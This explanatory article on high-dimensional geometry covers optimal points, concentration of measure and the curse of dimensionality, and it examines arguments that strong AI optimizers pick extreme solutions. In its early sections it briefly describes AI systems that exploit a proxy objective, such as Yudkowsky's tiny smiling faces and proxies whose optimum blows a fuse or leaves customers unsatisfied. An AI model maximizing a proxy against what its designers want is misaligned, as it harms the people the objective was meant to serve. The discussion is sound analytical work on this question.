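# High-dimensional geometry and why optimal points are atypical

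## Typical points, optimal points and a worked example

High-dimensional geometry is the study of spaces where locating a point takes many numbers, sometimes millions. An option described by a long list of properties is a point in such a space. For example, an engineer might describe a bridge by the thickness of every beam. Under many natural scoring methods, nearly all options score close to the average. The best option belongs to a set so small that random picking would in practice never land in it.

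Writers on AI safety use high-dimensional geometry to argue that a strong AI optimizer, a system very good at finding high-scoring options, will choose solutions unlike any its designers saw. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution will look to them like a "weird extreme".

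### The vocabulary

An option is anything a chooser could pick. The objective is the function that gives each option a score, and the optimum is the option with the highest score. A different objective usually has a different optimum. A feature is any measurable property of an option other than its score, and the dimension, d, is the number of features that can vary independently.

The baseline distribution is a probability distribution over options that describes what happens when nobody optimizes. An option is typical in a specified feature if most draws from the baseline distribution share its value for that feature. Physicists who study gases use the same idea. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) quantifies "most" by counting a statement as typical when it holds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. The standard deviation of a quantity measures how far it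 usually is from its average.

### One hundred switches

The example is a board with 100 on/off switches. An option is a complete setting of the board, d is 100, and the score is the number of switches that are on. Under the baseline distribution, a fair coin toss sets each switch, so all 2¹⁰⁰ settings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) are equally likely.

Random settings score 50 on average. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is d/4 = 25, so the standard deviation, its square root, is 5. About 96% of all settings score between 40 and 60. The optimum has every switch on and scores 100, which is (100 − 50)/5 = 10 standard deviations above the average. Only one setting scores that high, so a random draw selects it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This rarity is commonly measured as 100 "bits of optimization". A machine trying a billion random settings every second would take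 about 40 trillion years on average to find the optimum.

The contrast sharpens as the number of switches, d, grows. The average score is d/2 and the standard deviation is √d/2, so the optimum lies √d standard deviations above the average, which is 10 for a hundred switches and 100 for ten thousand. Meanwhile, the standard deviation shrinks from 5% of the number of switches to 0.5%. Real coin tosses also tend to land near the average. Mario Hubert's *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) cites a run of 10,000 tosses by Kerrich that gave 5,067 heads, a little over one standard deviation from 5,000.

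Taking the best of many random settings raises the score, but slowly. A random setting scores 74 or more about eight times in ten million, so the best of a million scores about 74. The best of a billion would score 79 or 80. *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes the general point that selecting from enough random draws can make a very unlikely result almost certain. Its example is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% counts both tails), but the largest of enough draws almost certainly exceeds 4.

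Suppose we search instead of sampling. We start from any random setting, flip the first switch and check the score. We keep the flip if the score rises and undo it if the score falls, then do the same with each remaining switch in turn. Each trial settles one switch permanently, so the board reaches 100 in at most 100 trials.

| Method | Settings tried | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One random setting | 1 | about 50 |
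| Best of a million random settings | 1,000,000 | about 74 |
| Single flips, switch picked at random each time | about 449 on average | 100 |
| Single flips, in order along the row | at most 100 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this problem OneMax, and *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) describes it as possibly the best-studied benchmark in the theory of random search methods. The 449 in the table comes from a formula in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013). The formula applies to a search method that flips a randomly chosen switch on each trial, regardless of which switches it has already tried, and keeps the flip if the score is no worse. The expected number of trials is very nearly d × H(d/2) − 1/2, where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. Much of the wait comes at the end, because when only one switch is still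 off, the method needs 100 more trials on average to pick it.

Even so, a few hundred crude search steps reach 100, while a million independent draws get no higher than 74. Sampling therefore does not show what search will find. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the same contrast to explain natural selection. The High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* retells his example, in which the target is a line from *Hamlet* with 23 symbols, each from an alphabet of 27. Random typing produces the line about once in 8 × 10³² attempts, while selection that keeps partial successes reaches it quickly.

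The advantage of search over sampling depends on the objective. On the switchboard, every flip changes the score by one point, so each trial shows whether one switch should be on, and a hundred trials are enough to set them all correctly. Suppose instead that the score is 1 when all the switches are on and 0 otherwise. A single flip then almost never changes the score, so searching step by step is no better than guessing.

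Random sampling fails on the switchboard when only the best sample is kept, but the samples can be useful together. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) describes how to use them when the best setting is an unknown pattern and the score counts the switches that match it. With high probability, on the order of d/log d random settings and their scores are enough to determine the pattern, even though none of those settings is close to it. This count does not include the computation needed to work out the pattern.

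### Atypical in which feature?

The optimum, with every switch on, is typically no farther from a random setting than any other setting is. It differs from a random setting in about 50 switches, give or take 5, and two random settings differ from each other by the same amount. This is because each switch in a random setting has an even chance of matching the corresponding switch in any given setting.

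The all-on optimum does stand out in other ways. Its longest run of "on" switches is 100, compared with about six in a random setting. Its neighbouring switches never differ, while those in a random setting differ about half the time. People have these features in mind when they call the all-on setting strange.

The optimum's unusual appearance has little to do with its being an optimum. Suppose 100 coin tosses determine a secret on/off pattern, and the score is the number of switches that match it. The arithmetic stays the same. Random settings average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the optimum scores 100 and has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being drawn at random, and single flips still find it in at most 100 trials. But the optimum is now the secret pattern, with about half its switches on, a longest run of about six, and adjacent switches that differ about half the time. Without the scores, nobody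 could pick it out from a pile of random settings.

The essential point goes back two centuries to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who explained in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) that people sort possible events into classes and regard the classes that contain very few events as extraordinary. A hundred heads in a row is as likely as any other particular sequence, but it seems extraordinary because people put it in the small class of regular sequences rather than the enormous class of irregular ones. Similarly, people are astonished when someone draws the only white ball among a million, but not when someone draws number 475813 from an urn of a million numbered tickets, which is equally unlikely, because nobody has put that number in a special class.

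Without some limit on which features count, everything would be atypical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* makes this argument for infinite sequences of coin tosses, and it also applies to the switchboard. For any given setting, the property of being different from it is typical, because every other setting has that property. The given setting lacks it and is therefore atypical in that respect. A claim of atypicality therefore has to name the feature in advance.

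A claim that an optimal point is atypical also has to name the baseline, meaning the distribution of outcomes without optimization. In a 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistics, Bob Carpenter simulated a million runs of 100 trials in which each trial had an 80% chance of success. The counts ranged from 59 to 96, and no run reached 100. Under that baseline, the all-success outcome has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and lies 5 standard deviations above the average. With fair coins as the baseline, the same outcome lies 10 standard deviations above the average.

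### Four claims

"The optimum is atypical" can mean at least four things, and arguments about optimizers often slide from one to another:

1. The optimum has an unusual score.
2. The optimum is unusual in features other than its score.
3. Nobody would have imagined the optimum.
4. The optimum is bad.

The optimum has an unusual score almost by definition, since it is whatever scores highest. The exceptions are objectives where a large share of options tie for the highest score. If the score is 1 for any setting with at least 30 switches on and 0 for the rest, almost every random setting is optimal.

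Expecting an optimal point to have unusual features requires a reason that connects those features to the score, as the secret pattern shows. Yudkowsky, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that a search that maximizes one quantity tends to push unconstrained quantities to extreme values. For example, a machine that makes as many smiling faces as possible will make each one tiny, because smaller faces leave room for more. This argument depends on the trade-off between the number of faces and their size. Without such a trade-off, as on the switchboard, it gives no reason to expect unusual features.

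Rarity under the baseline is a poor guide to whether a designer will think of the optimum, which depends partly on how people think. The all-on setting is ten standard deviations from the baseline mean, but it is the first thing anybody would suggest. Nobody would guess the secret pattern, even though it looks entirely ordinary. A related wiki page, *unforeseen maximum*, treats the designer's failure to think of the true maximum as a separate problem from the maximum's being extreme.

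Calling the optimum bad means judging it by a second objective, the one people really care about, and the objective being optimized is then a proxy for it. If the owner of the board only wants every lamp lit, the all-on setting is perfect. But suppose a fuse blows when more than 80 switches are on. Only about one random setting in seven billion would blow it, so a million random trials, including the best of them, would almost certainly be safe. The step-by-step search blows the fuse within 100 trials.

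*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that pursue a fixed goal. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. The result depends on those conditions, and other conditions give the opposite answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the proxy and the true objective never differ by more than ε on any available course of action, the proxy's optimum falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, however hard the search. The fuse violates that assumption, because the proxy is exactly right on nearly every setting and badly wrong on a few.

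Proxies that go wrong are easy to construct. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant whose score rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, but whose highest feasible score occurs when satisfaction is zero. On what the paper calls an optimistic reading, its results show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Yudkowsky's argument also relies on more than geometry. His page lists the complexity of human values among its premises, and he grants that if those values were simple enough to specify in full, the highest-scoring strategy would be the one people wanted.

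## Where the volume of balls and cubes lies (to the 1950s)

Suppose we replace each two-position switch on the switchboard with a dial that can stop anywhere between 0 and 1. An option is now a list of 100 numbers, and together the options fill a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The old switchboard settings are the cube's 2¹⁰⁰ corners, where every dial is at 0 or 1.

We cannot count the positions of a continuous dial, so we measure volume instead. The baseline distribution is uniform, so the probability that a random option lands in a region equals that region's share of the cube's volume. To learn what typical options look like, we need to find where most of the volume lies. We start with a ball.

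### The outer shell of a ball

If we shrink a square to 95% of its width, its area falls to 0.95², or about 90% of what it was. Shrinking an ordinary cube in the same way reduces its volume to 0.95³, or about 86%. Each extra dimension brings another factor of 0.95. In general, shrinking a d-dimensional body by a fraction s in every direction multiplies its volume by (1 − s)ᵈ. This holds for any shape because we can fill any body with tiny cubes, each of which loses the same share of its volume.

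In 100 dimensions, a ball with 95% of the original radius has 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the original volume. The other 99.4% lies in the outer 5% of the radius. In three dimensions, that outer layer holds 14%. Half of the 100-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outer 0.7% of its radius.

According to the University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data*, shrinking every length in a d-dimensional body by a fraction s leaves at most e⁻ˢᵈ of its volume, where e is about 2.718. Setting s to 1/d shows that an outer shell 1/d of the radius thick always holds at least 63% of a ball's volume. In a thousand dimensions, that shell is a thousandth of the radius thick.

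If nearly all points lie near the surface, then a point near the surface is typical and one near the centre is unusual. The slogan "All points are outliers," which appears in lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts, is therefore misleading.

An optimum on the surface of a high-dimensional ball can have an ordinary score or a rare one, depending on how options are scored. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and 100 dimensions. If an option's score is its distance from the centre, random options score 0.990 on average with a standard deviation of 0.0098, so the optimum, at 1, is only about one standard deviation above the average. If the score is instead how far the option lies in one chosen direction, such as north, random options score 0 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the optimum, again at 1, is about ten standard deviations above the average.

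### The ball inside the cube

The largest ball that fits inside the cube of dial settings has a radius of 0.5 and touches the middle of every face. When d is even, a ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) × rᵈ / (d/2)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d/2. A similar formula covers odd d. The cube's volume is 1, so the ball's volume is also the fraction of the cube it fills.

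| Dimension | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Carpenter checked the first part of this decline by simulation in a case study for Stan. He drew 100,000 random points in each dimension from 1 to 10 and counted those inside the ball. The share fell from 78.4% in two dimensions to 0.2% in ten.

The ball fills a smaller share of the cube as dimensions are added, because every dial adds to a point's distance from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of each dial's squared distance from 0.5, and a point is inside the ball only if this sum is below 0.25. A random dial contributes 1/12 on average, so the average sum for d dials is d/12. This average reaches 0.25 at three dimensions and keeps growing, while the ball's limit stays at 0.25. With 100 dials, the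 average sum is 8.33.

In the 100-dimensional cube, the middle of a face is 0.5 from the centre, a random point is about 2.9 away, and a corner is 5 away.

### Near a face but not near a corner

That part of Carpenter's case study is titled "All of the Volume is in the Corners". The title is true if "the corners" means everything outside the ball, as it does in the case study. Many readers will take it to mean that random points lie close to corners, which is false.

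A dial is near an end if it is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and a random dial has a 10% chance of this. A point is near a face of the cube if at least one of its 100 dials is near an end. The chance that none is near an end is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, so nearly every point is near a face. But a point is near a corner only if all 100 dials are near an end, and the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for all of the cube's more than 10³⁰ corners combined.

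A typical setting has about ten of its hundred dials near an end, give or take three. It is about 2.9 from both its nearest corner and the centre, because a random dial is, on average, as far from its nearest end as from its midpoint.

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is near its faces, and almost none of it is near its corners. The concentration of volume near the boundary therefore doesn't explain why optima sit in corners, though people sometimes give it as the reason.

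### When the optimum is a corner

The objective can put the optimum at a corner. Suppose the score is the sum of all the dial settings. Turning up any dial raises the score, so the optimum is the corner where every dial is at 1. The same is true of any objective that rises steadily with each dial. If the score instead falls steadily as some of the dials go up, those dials belong at 0, and the optimum is a different corner.

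This argument does not use volume. It works equally well for a single dial, where 90% of positions are not near an end. The number of dimensions affects only how rare the corner is. With 100 dials, the sum has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the optimum is about 17 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 10 on the switchboard.

Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces has an objective of this kind, because the score rises steadily as the faces shrink.

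Other objectives peak in the interior. Suppose each dial sets the amount of one ingredient in a sauce, and too little or too much of any ingredient spoils the sauce. If the best amount of every ingredient is 0.5, and the score falls by the squared distance from that recipe, the optimum is the centre of the cube.

The centre is a very unusual setting. The squared distance from the centre averages 8.33 across random settings. Each of the 100 dials adds 1/180 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(100/180), or about 0.75. The centre, with a squared distance of 0, is about 11 standard deviations below the average, and a corner, with a squared distance of 25, is about 22 above it.

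| Point | Squared distance from the centre | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 11 below |
| Random setting | about 8.33 | usually within 2 |
| Corner | 25 | 22 above |

At the centre, every dial is exactly at its average position, but this combination almost never occurs. An atypical option therefore need not be extreme on any dial. Squared distance barely varies over a high-dimensional space, and mathematicians later proved the same for smooth functions in general. Similarly, points drawn from a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions rarely fall near its peak.

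An interior optimum can also look ordinary. Suppose the best recipe is a random setting of the 100 dials, kept secret from the cook. This is the continuous version of the secret on/off pattern. The recipe's score is still about nine standard deviations above the average, but its distance from the centre is about 2.9 and about ten of its dials are near an end, both of which are typical of a random setting.

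An objective can also rise steadily along some features and peak partway along others. The optimum then has the first group at the ends of their ranges and the others in between. To predict where an optimum will be, we need to know how the objective responds to each feature, which we can't infer from the shape of the space.

### The average airman

The best-known example of an atypical centre comes from the US Air Force. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, searched for an average man among 4,063 Air Force flying personnel and found none. He wanted to warn designers against fitting equipment to average body dimensions.

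Daniels's sample was flying personnel in general, and he chose ten measurements that were useful for designing clothes, although people often retell the study as one about pilots and cockpits. He expected that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result.

Daniels counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25% to 30% of men. He started with height and kept the 1,055 men who were near average. Of those, he kept the men who also had a near-average chest, and so on through all ten measurements. The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the measurements were independent. It comes from multiplying the shares of the full sample that Daniels recorded as average on each measurement.

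| Measurement added | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

A quick estimate gives a similar answer. If each measurement independently had a 30% chance of being average, a man would be average on all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so the expected number among 4,063 men is 0.02. Using the recorded shares instead of 30% gives 0.01, even though the range for necks was unusually wide. Daniels rounded his limits to whole centimetres, which made that range about a full standard deviation wide, and 42% of the men fell inside it.

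If the measurements were independent, we would expect to find nobody who was average on all ten. It is more surprising that two men lasted through nine steps, when the expected number was 0.05. This happened because body measurements are correlated. A man with an average chest, for example, is more likely than others to have an average waist. The first nine measurements reduced the sample about as much as six independent ones would have. If all ten had been perfectly correlated, about a quarter of the men would have been average on everything. The geometry depends on how many features can vary independently, and a long list of measurements can overstate that number.

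Adding up Daniels's counts shows that a typical airman was near average on about 2.8 of the ten measurements, a figure that does not depend on how the measurements are correlated. A man who was near average on all ten would have been very unusual in that respect, although none of his measurements would have been extreme.

Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who remained after nine steps. The man was in the middle 40% of the population on 62 of them, below that band on 29, and above it on 9. A man picked at random would be inside the band on about 40 of 100 measurements, so this man was closer to average than most, but he was still outside the band on 38.

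The average man is also easy to imagine, and designers think of him first, which is why Daniels needed to write his warning. Whether he is a good target depends on what the designer is making. If a doorway is exactly as tall as the average man, everyone taller has to stoop. Daniels calculated that a doorway for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of the Air Force through upright. More people fit through a taller door, so on that measure alone the average height is a poor choice.

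### The curse of dimensionality

Daniels could point designers to published tables for single measurements but not for combinations of them, because the number of combinations, in his words, "approaches the infinite". The survey had 131 measurements, and there are about 290 trillion ways to choose ten of them. The laboratory instead offered to work out each design problem separately.

The mathematician Richard Bellman encountered the same growth in computing, and in 1957 he named it the "curse of dimensionality". He was working on dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. It records the best result still available for every situation that could arise at the last step, then uses those records to find the best decision in every situation one step earlier. It repeats this until it reaches the start.

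The difficulty is that there can be too many situations to store. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) count these situations as points on a grid. If N numbers describe a situation and the computer considers M values of each, it has to store results for Mᴺ situations. With 100 values per number, one number needs 100 stored results, two need 10,000, three need a million and five need ten billion. Bellman and Dreyfus, who worked at the RAND Corporation, wrote that a million was beyond the computers they had.

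Better computers have moved the limit only slightly, because each added dial multiplies the work by 100. A grid with 100 positions for each of our 100 dials has 10²⁰⁰ points. Even a grid with only the two end positions for each dial has 2¹⁰⁰ points, the same number as in the switchboard example. In the finer grid, about 87% of the points have at least one dial at its lowest or highest position, which shows the crowding towards the faces.

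Bellman and Dreyfus had a partial remedy, which was to approximate the whole table by a sum of polynomials and store only the coefficients. For five numbers and polynomials up to degree 10, that meant storing 3,003 coefficients instead of ten billion results, one for each grid point. The computer then had to recalculate a result whenever it needed one, so the method saved memory but took more computing time. They tested it on a problem with a single variable, where its results were close to those from the full grid.

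The saving relies on the results changing smoothly enough for a few polynomials to approximate them, so there is no saving when a function jumps unpredictably from one grid point to the next. The single-flip search on the switchboard also relies on structure to avoid the curse of dimensionality, since each switch affects the score separately.

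## Concentration of measure (1922 to the 1990s)

Smoothness, which let Bellman and Dreyfus compress their tables, also limits how much a score can vary. In many high-dimensional spaces, every smooth function is nearly constant on almost all of the volume. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the simplest example is a linear score on a sphere.

### A linear score on the sphere

In this example, the options are the points on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Each point is a list of 1,000 coordinates whose squares add up to 1. The baseline distribution is uniform over the surface. The score is the first coordinate, which we can picture as how far north the point lies, from −1 at the south pole, through 0 on the equator, to 1 at the north pole.

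All the coordinates have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/1,000. The average score is 0, so the variance of the score is also 1/1,000 and its standard deviation is about 0.032. The optimum is the north pole, whose score of 1 is 31.6 standard deviations above the average.

To find the chance of a high score, we slice the sphere by latitude. The slice at latitude θ is a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, and its size is proportional to (cos θ)⁹⁹⁸. A score above 0.5, half the maximum, means a latitude above 30°, where the cosine is 0.866 and its 998th power is about 5 × 10⁻⁶³. Adding up the slices from 30° to the pole and dividing by the total for all latitudes gives a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶⁵, or about 213 bits of optimization.

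| Dimension | Share of the surface scoring between −0.1 and 0.1 | Chance of scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 68% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The Abel Prize's *Concentration of measure* (2024), an explainer for general readers, describes how almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a small belt around the equator. This is true whichever point is chosen as the north pole, so two random points are almost always close to a right angle apart.

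### Lévy's nearly constant functions

The French mathematician Paul Lévy reached a much more general result while editing the papers of René Gateaux, who had died in the First World War. According to *The ghosts of the Ecole Normale*, a history of this work, Gateaux wanted to find the average of a score whose input is a whole curve. He approximated the curve by n steps, which made it a point in an n-dimensional ball, then averaged the score over the ball and let n grow.

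In a 1922 book, Lévy found that under very general assumptions the score is almost constant over the ball, which leaves little to average. As n grows, the share of the ball where the score differs from a single value by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. His simple example was a score that depends only on distance from the centre, which barely varies because nearly all of the volume lies near the surface. Lévy saw this result as a nuisance, concluded that his continuity condition was too strong, and looked for a weaker one.

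The modern theorem adds a rate. A function on the sphere has Lipschitz constant 1 if its value never changes by more than the distance moved along the surface. Let M be the median score, with half of the surface at or below it and half at or above it. For every function f of this kind, a random point in d dimensions satisfies

P(|f − M| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(d − 2)t²/2).

Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994) gives a version with a slightly better constant. If the Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1, t/L replaces t.

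In 1,000 dimensions, the chance of differing from the median by 0.2 or more is at most 4 in a billion. For a difference of 0.5 or more, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁴. The true probability for the linear score is 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴, about ten orders of magnitude smaller than the bound.

The theorem is looser, but it covers scores with far more complicated shapes. For example, we could scatter a million landmarks over the sphere and score each point by its distance from the nearest one. This score has many ridges and valleys, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, so almost every point has almost the same score.

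### The isoperimetric argument

The proof starts from the fact that, among all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap grows the least when we add every point within a distance t of it. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, credit this isoperimetric theorem to Schmidt in 1948 and Lévy in 1951, who proved it independently.

Thickening the southern half of an ordinary globe by 0.1, or just under 6 degrees of latitude, raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 1,000 dimensions, the same thickening raises the share to more than 99.9%, because the added strip contains most of the belt's northern half. Thickening by 0.2 leaves out only about one ten-billionth of the surface. A hemisphere is a round cap, so any other region that covers at least half of the sphere grows to at least the same share when thickened by the same amount, even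 if it consists of millions of scattered specks.

The bound on scores follows from the bound on regions. Let A be the set of points that score M or less, which covers at least half of the sphere. Any point within t of A scores at most t more than some point in A, and so at most M + t. Points that score higher therefore lie more than t from A, and they make up at most exp(−(d − 2)t²/2) of the sphere. The same argument for points scoring M or more bounds the share that score below M − t, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

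The argument also shows that latitude, in radians, is the score that varies the most, because the points at or below its median form exactly a hemisphere. No other function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a larger share of points more than t above its median.

### Milman's random slices

Concentration became a general tool in the early 1970s, when Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. *The heritage of P. Lévy in geometrical functional analysis* (Milman, 1988) lists the proof among his papers of 1971. Dvoretzky had proved that, in high enough dimension, every convex body that is symmetric about its centre, such as a cube, has a slice through its centre that is very nearly an ellipsoid. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, states that the slice can have a dimension proportional to log n for a body in n dimensions, and that this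 rate is the best possible for a cube.

A high-dimensional cube extends roughly the same distance from its centre in most directions, so it is a better place to look for round slices than it seems. In 1,000 dimensions, the distance from the centre to a corner is 31.6 times the distance to the middle of a face, but in a random direction the cube usually extends only about 8 to 11 times the distance to the middle of a face.

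Milman's idea was to choose the slice at random. After a suitable stretching of the body, the argument runs as follows:

1. Give each direction a score, namely the factor by which we would have to inflate the body for it to reach the unit sphere in that direction. This score is smooth, so by Lévy's inequality it is close to its median in almost every direction.
2. Pick a random slice and mark closely spaced directions in it. Each marked direction is itself a random direction, so the chance that its score is far from the median is tiny.
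3. The number of marks needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the slice. If that dimension is low enough, the tiny chances still add up to much less than 1, and most slices have no bad marks at all.
4. Smoothness covers the gaps between the marks, so the body extends almost equally far in every direction of the slice, and the slice is nearly round.

Milman thus proved that a round slice exists without constructing one, by showing that most slices are round.

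He and others also extended the idea beyond the sphere. Talagrand, who credits this formulation to Milman's work with Mikhail Gromov and Gideon Schechtman, defines a concentration function α(t) for any space with a distance and a probability distribution. It is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after the set is expanded by a distance t, given that the original set holds at least half of the probability. The step from regions to scores works as before, with α(t) in place of the exponential. Boucheron and colleagues point out that an upper bound on α(t) is enough, so there is no need to find the worst-case set, which is often the hardest part of an isoperimetric problem.

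### The Gaussian version

Suppose instead that each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Borell, and separately Sudakov and Tsirelson, solved the isoperimetric problem for this distribution in the mid-1970s. The slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a function with Lipschitz constant 1, the probability of exceeding the median by t or more is at most the probability that a single coordinate exceeds t, which is at most ½ exp(−t²/2).

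The formula no longer depends on the dimension, so a gain of 5 has a probability of at most 3 in ten million whether there are ten coordinates or ten million.

This agrees with the result for the sphere once we allow for scale. A typical point of the bell-curve distribution lies about √d from the origin, so we divide distances by √d to compare it with the unit sphere. A distance t becomes t/√d, and the sphere's bound becomes roughly exp(−t²/2). How rare an improvement is therefore depends on its size relative to the whole space. A gain of 0.5 is a large part of the distance to the pole on the unit sphere, but an ordinary fluctuation in the bell-curve space, where the comparable gain in 1,000 dimensions is about 16.

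### Talagrand and independent coordinates

In many problems, the coordinates are independent but don't follow a bell curve or lie on a sphere, as with the switches on the switchboard. In the 1970s and 1980s, mathematicians handled these problems with the martingale method, which reveals the coordinates one at a time and tracks how the expected final score changes.

Suppose flipping any one switch changes the score by at most one point, however the others are set. The expected scores that could result from each reveal then differ by at most one point. The ups and downs partly cancel, as in a random walk, so after d reveals the expected score has typically moved by about √d rather than d. The chance that the final score differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2t²/d), a result called the bounded differences inequality. With 100 switches and t = 30, this bound is about 3 in 100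 million. The one-point condition holds for a simple count of the "on" switches, and it can also hold for scores in which the switches interact in complicated ways.

This method accounts for the largest effect each coordinate could have at any point. Michel Talagrand found a way to use the fact that often only a few coordinates matter at a given point, and that these coordinates vary from point to point.

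Talagrand introduced a new way to measure the distance from a point x to a set A. Each coordinate has a weight, and the distance between two points is the sum of the weights of the coordinates where they differ. Milman and Schechtman had already proved concentration for weights fixed in advance, but Talagrand lets the weights depend on x. He chooses the weights that put x as far as possible from the nearest member of A, as long as their squares add up to no more than 1. *Talagrand's Concentration Inequality* (2006) gives the exact statement, which implies that if A has probability at least 1/2, the chance that a random point is at distance t or more from A is at most 2 exp(−t²/4).

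One of Talagrand's applications shows the advantage of this. If 10,000 random numbers are written in a row and some are crossed out so that the rest increase from left to right, the longest list that can remain usually has a little over 190 numbers. Replacing one of the 10,000 numbers changes this length by at most 1, so the bounded differences inequality applies with d = 10,000.

For Talagrand's method, let m be the median length, and let A be the rows whose longest list has m numbers or fewer. Consider a row whose longest list has m + t numbers. Give each number in that list the weight 1/√(m + t), and give every other number the weight 0. We have to change at least t of the listed numbers to put this row in A, so the row is at least t/√(m + t) away from A. The chance of such a row is therefore at most 2 exp(−t²/(4(m + t))). For a length 100 above its usual value, this bound is about 0.04%,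 compared with 14% from bounded differences. The improvement comes from giving no weight to the thousands of numbers outside the list.

Earlier proofs of isoperimetric theorems reshaped a set step by step until it reached the worst case. Talagrand reports that considerable efforts to do this for his new distance failed, perhaps because the worst-case sets are too complicated. He instead used induction, assuming the inequality for a given number of coordinates and proving it for one more. *A new look at independence* (Talagrand, 1996) presents the subject as a generalization of the classical bounds for sums of independent variables. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (Guédon and Prochno, 2024) lists concentration as one of the three areas for which he won the prize, and traces its later use in statistics and machine learning.

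Talagrand writes that he first saw how widely the inequality applied while supervising a calculus exam. He was thinking about bin packing, the problem of fitting items of random sizes into as few boxes as possible. In each of his examples, the function that concentrates is the optimal value of an optimization problem, such as the smallest number of boxes. Almost every random list of items needs almost the same number of boxes, so this minimum is predictable, but the best packing for any particular list may be extremely rare among all possible packings.

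### The price of an improvement by sampling

On the sphere, options that beat the median by a fixed amount t make up a share of at most exp(−(d − 2)t²/2). The average number of random draws needed to find one is the reciprocal of that share, so it is at least about exp(dt²/2). The table gives this minimum for 1,000 dimensions and the exact figure for the linear score.

| Gain over the median | Minimum for any score with Lipschitz constant 1 | Linear score |
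|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 draws | 1,300 draws |
| 0.2 | 470 million | 12 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ | 10⁶⁴ |

Doubling the dimension roughly squares the minimum. As with the switchboard, these figures apply to blind sampling, not to search. Suppose the score is linear but its best direction is unknown. We can try the 1,000 points where one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. Each score gives one component of the best direction, so after 1,000 trials we know the optimum exactly.

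An exponentially small region can also matter when some other process leads into it. In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, Ananth and Yue (2026) study models that learn the forces between atoms. They construct a smooth model that is wrong only in a region with exponentially small probability under the true distribution. Random samples almost never reveal the fault, but a simulation that starts in the region can stay trapped there for an exponentially long time. They prove a similar result for simulations that start from the training data, even when the model fits those data perfectly. These are worst-case constructions, and they do not claim that any particular model has such a fault.

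### Steep scores and linked features

Concentration can fail when the score jumps abruptly. If every point north of the equator scores 1 and every other point scores −1, half of the sphere gets each score, in any number of dimensions. Even a tiny step across the equator changes the score by 2, so the score has no Lipschitz constant.

Some concentration bounds require more than smoothness. Under Talagrand's inequality, the chance that a function of independent coordinates between 0 and 1 exceeds its median by t is at most 2 exp(−t²/4), whatever the dimension. Ledoux states the inequality for functions that are convex as well as Lipschitz. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points.

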